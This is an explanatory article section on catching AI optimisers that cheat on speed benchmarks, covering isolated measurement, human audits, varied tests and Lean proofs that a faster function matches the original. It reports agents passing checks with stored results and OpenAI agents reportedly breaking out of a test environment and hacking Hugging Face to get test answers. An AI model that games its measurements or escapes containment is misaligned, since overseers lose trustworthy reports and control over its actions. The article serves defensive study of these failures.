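| Isolated measurement | Tampering with the clock, the tests or the answers | Shortcuts inside the program itself |
| Audits by people | Suspicious results of many kinds | Shortcuts with unremarkable scores |

Changing the workload can be very effective against ordinary bugs. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested 10 kernels with planted mistakes typical of AI, along with 16 sound ones. Tests with varied inputs and a more precise reference rejected all 10 faulty kernels and accepted all 16 sound ones on five types of graphics chip. But Sarkar chose the mistakes in advance, so the result doesn't show how well such tests catch unexpected faults.

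Isolation stops an optimiser from changing the measurement, but not from exploiting a weakness in it. Luo and colleagues let their agents edit only the kernel and kept the timing program and data fixed, but the agents found that stored results would pass. Isolation can also fail. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test.

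People can recognise a shortcut that no automatic check anticipated, but they can't read everything. Cui and colleagues looked closely at speedups that seemed too large to be true, so a shortcut that saved 10% wouldn't have stood out. The US standards institute NIST used software to search records of agent tests for cheating and had people confirm each case, but it warns that this process could still have missed some.

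An owner can combine these defences by running hidden, varied tests on every change and having people examine the changes with surprising gains. Even then, the tests cover only some of the possible inputs.

### Proving that the faster program gives the same results

A mathematical proof can cover every input. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a faster version of a program and a proof that it gives the same results as the original. They used Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check proofs.

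Write *f* for the old function, *f*′ for the new one, and *t*(*f*′) for the time the new one takes on a chosen set of inputs. The agent's task is to

minimise *t*(*f*′), subject to a proof that *f*(*x*) = *f*′(*x*) for every input *x*.

The old function defines what counts as correct. Otherwise, someone would have to write down everything the function should do, and the optimiser could drop any behaviour they left out.

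To accept a new version, the checking software

1. puts the new function and its proof into a fresh copy of the code, where the old function is unchanged,
2. has Lean check every step of the proof and rejects any added assumptions, and
3. makes sure that the function that will run is the one in the proof.

One of the functions finds the length of the longest rising sequence that can be made by deleting numbers from a list. For each number, the old version tries both keeping it and skipping it, so each extra number can double the work. The agent's version fills in a table, and its work grows only with the square of the list's length. It was about 4,468 times as fast on the test inputs, a speedup large enough that an auditor might suspect a shortcut. The agent's proof that the table lookup always gives the same result as the old method rules out a wrong answer.

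A proof can also separate specialising from cheating. Suppose a fast function *g* gives the right answer only for sorted lists. The optimiser can prove that *g* is correct for those lists and write a program that uses *g* for them and *f* for all others. The program gives the same results as *f* on every input, though it must check each time whether the list is sorted. The owner can then safely show the optimiser typical inputs, because tuning the program to them can affect only its speed.

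#### What the agents achieved

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found faster versions of 156 of 189 small functions and proved them equal to the originals. Across all 189, the median speedup was 1.117 times, and 38 functions became more than twice as fast.

The median gain is small enough for timing errors to matter. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier study that timed pairs of identical programs and found an apparent speedup of 1.12 times on average. They therefore timed the old and new versions in nine paired trials and alternated which one ran first.

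Few everyday programs are written in Lean, so the researchers also built a system that translates programs into it from other languages. In 17 translated applications, agents made 92 functions faster, with a median speedup of 1.4 times. The whole applications ran faster in 47 of 51 scenarios, but the average speedup was only 1.12 times because each function accounts for only part of an application's running time. If a function takes up 23% of the time, making it 1.86 times as fast speeds up the whole application by about 12%.

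Translating a program into Lean currently loses far more speed than this optimisation gains. On average, the optimised Lean applications ran at about 15% of the speed of the original programs. In a larger group of 40 programs, the translations passed 88% of the tests that the originals passed. The proofs don't rule out translation errors, because they only show that each optimised function matches its translation. Ye and colleagues suggest using existing tools that model some Rust programs as Lean functions. An agent could then prove two versions equal while the owner keeps running the Rust code, though the owner would have to trust the modelling tool.

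### What a proof can't cover

The method currently works only for functions whose behaviour Lean fully defines. It does not cover functions that read files, use a network or run several tasks at once, unless somebody first builds a mathematical model of these operations.

Exact equality can also be too strict. Many ways of speeding up a GPU kernel change the order of its additions, which slightly alters the rounding. The owner could instead ask for a proof that the results always agree to within, say, 0.1%, but Ye and colleagues warn that any condition looser than equality could let the optimiser drop behaviour that users rely on.

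The proof also doesn't cover speed, which the owner still has to measure. A new version could give identical results but be slower on inputs outside the speed test, or use more memory. Because it must match the old version exactly, it keeps all the old version's mistakes.

Many tasks have no exact reference behaviour to match. Two good replies from the support agent can use different words, and a version that resolves 84% of requests instead of 80% has to answer some of them differently. The company could still use proofs for ordinary code around the agent, such as the refund calculation, but it needs tests and people who read the conversations to judge the agent's replies.
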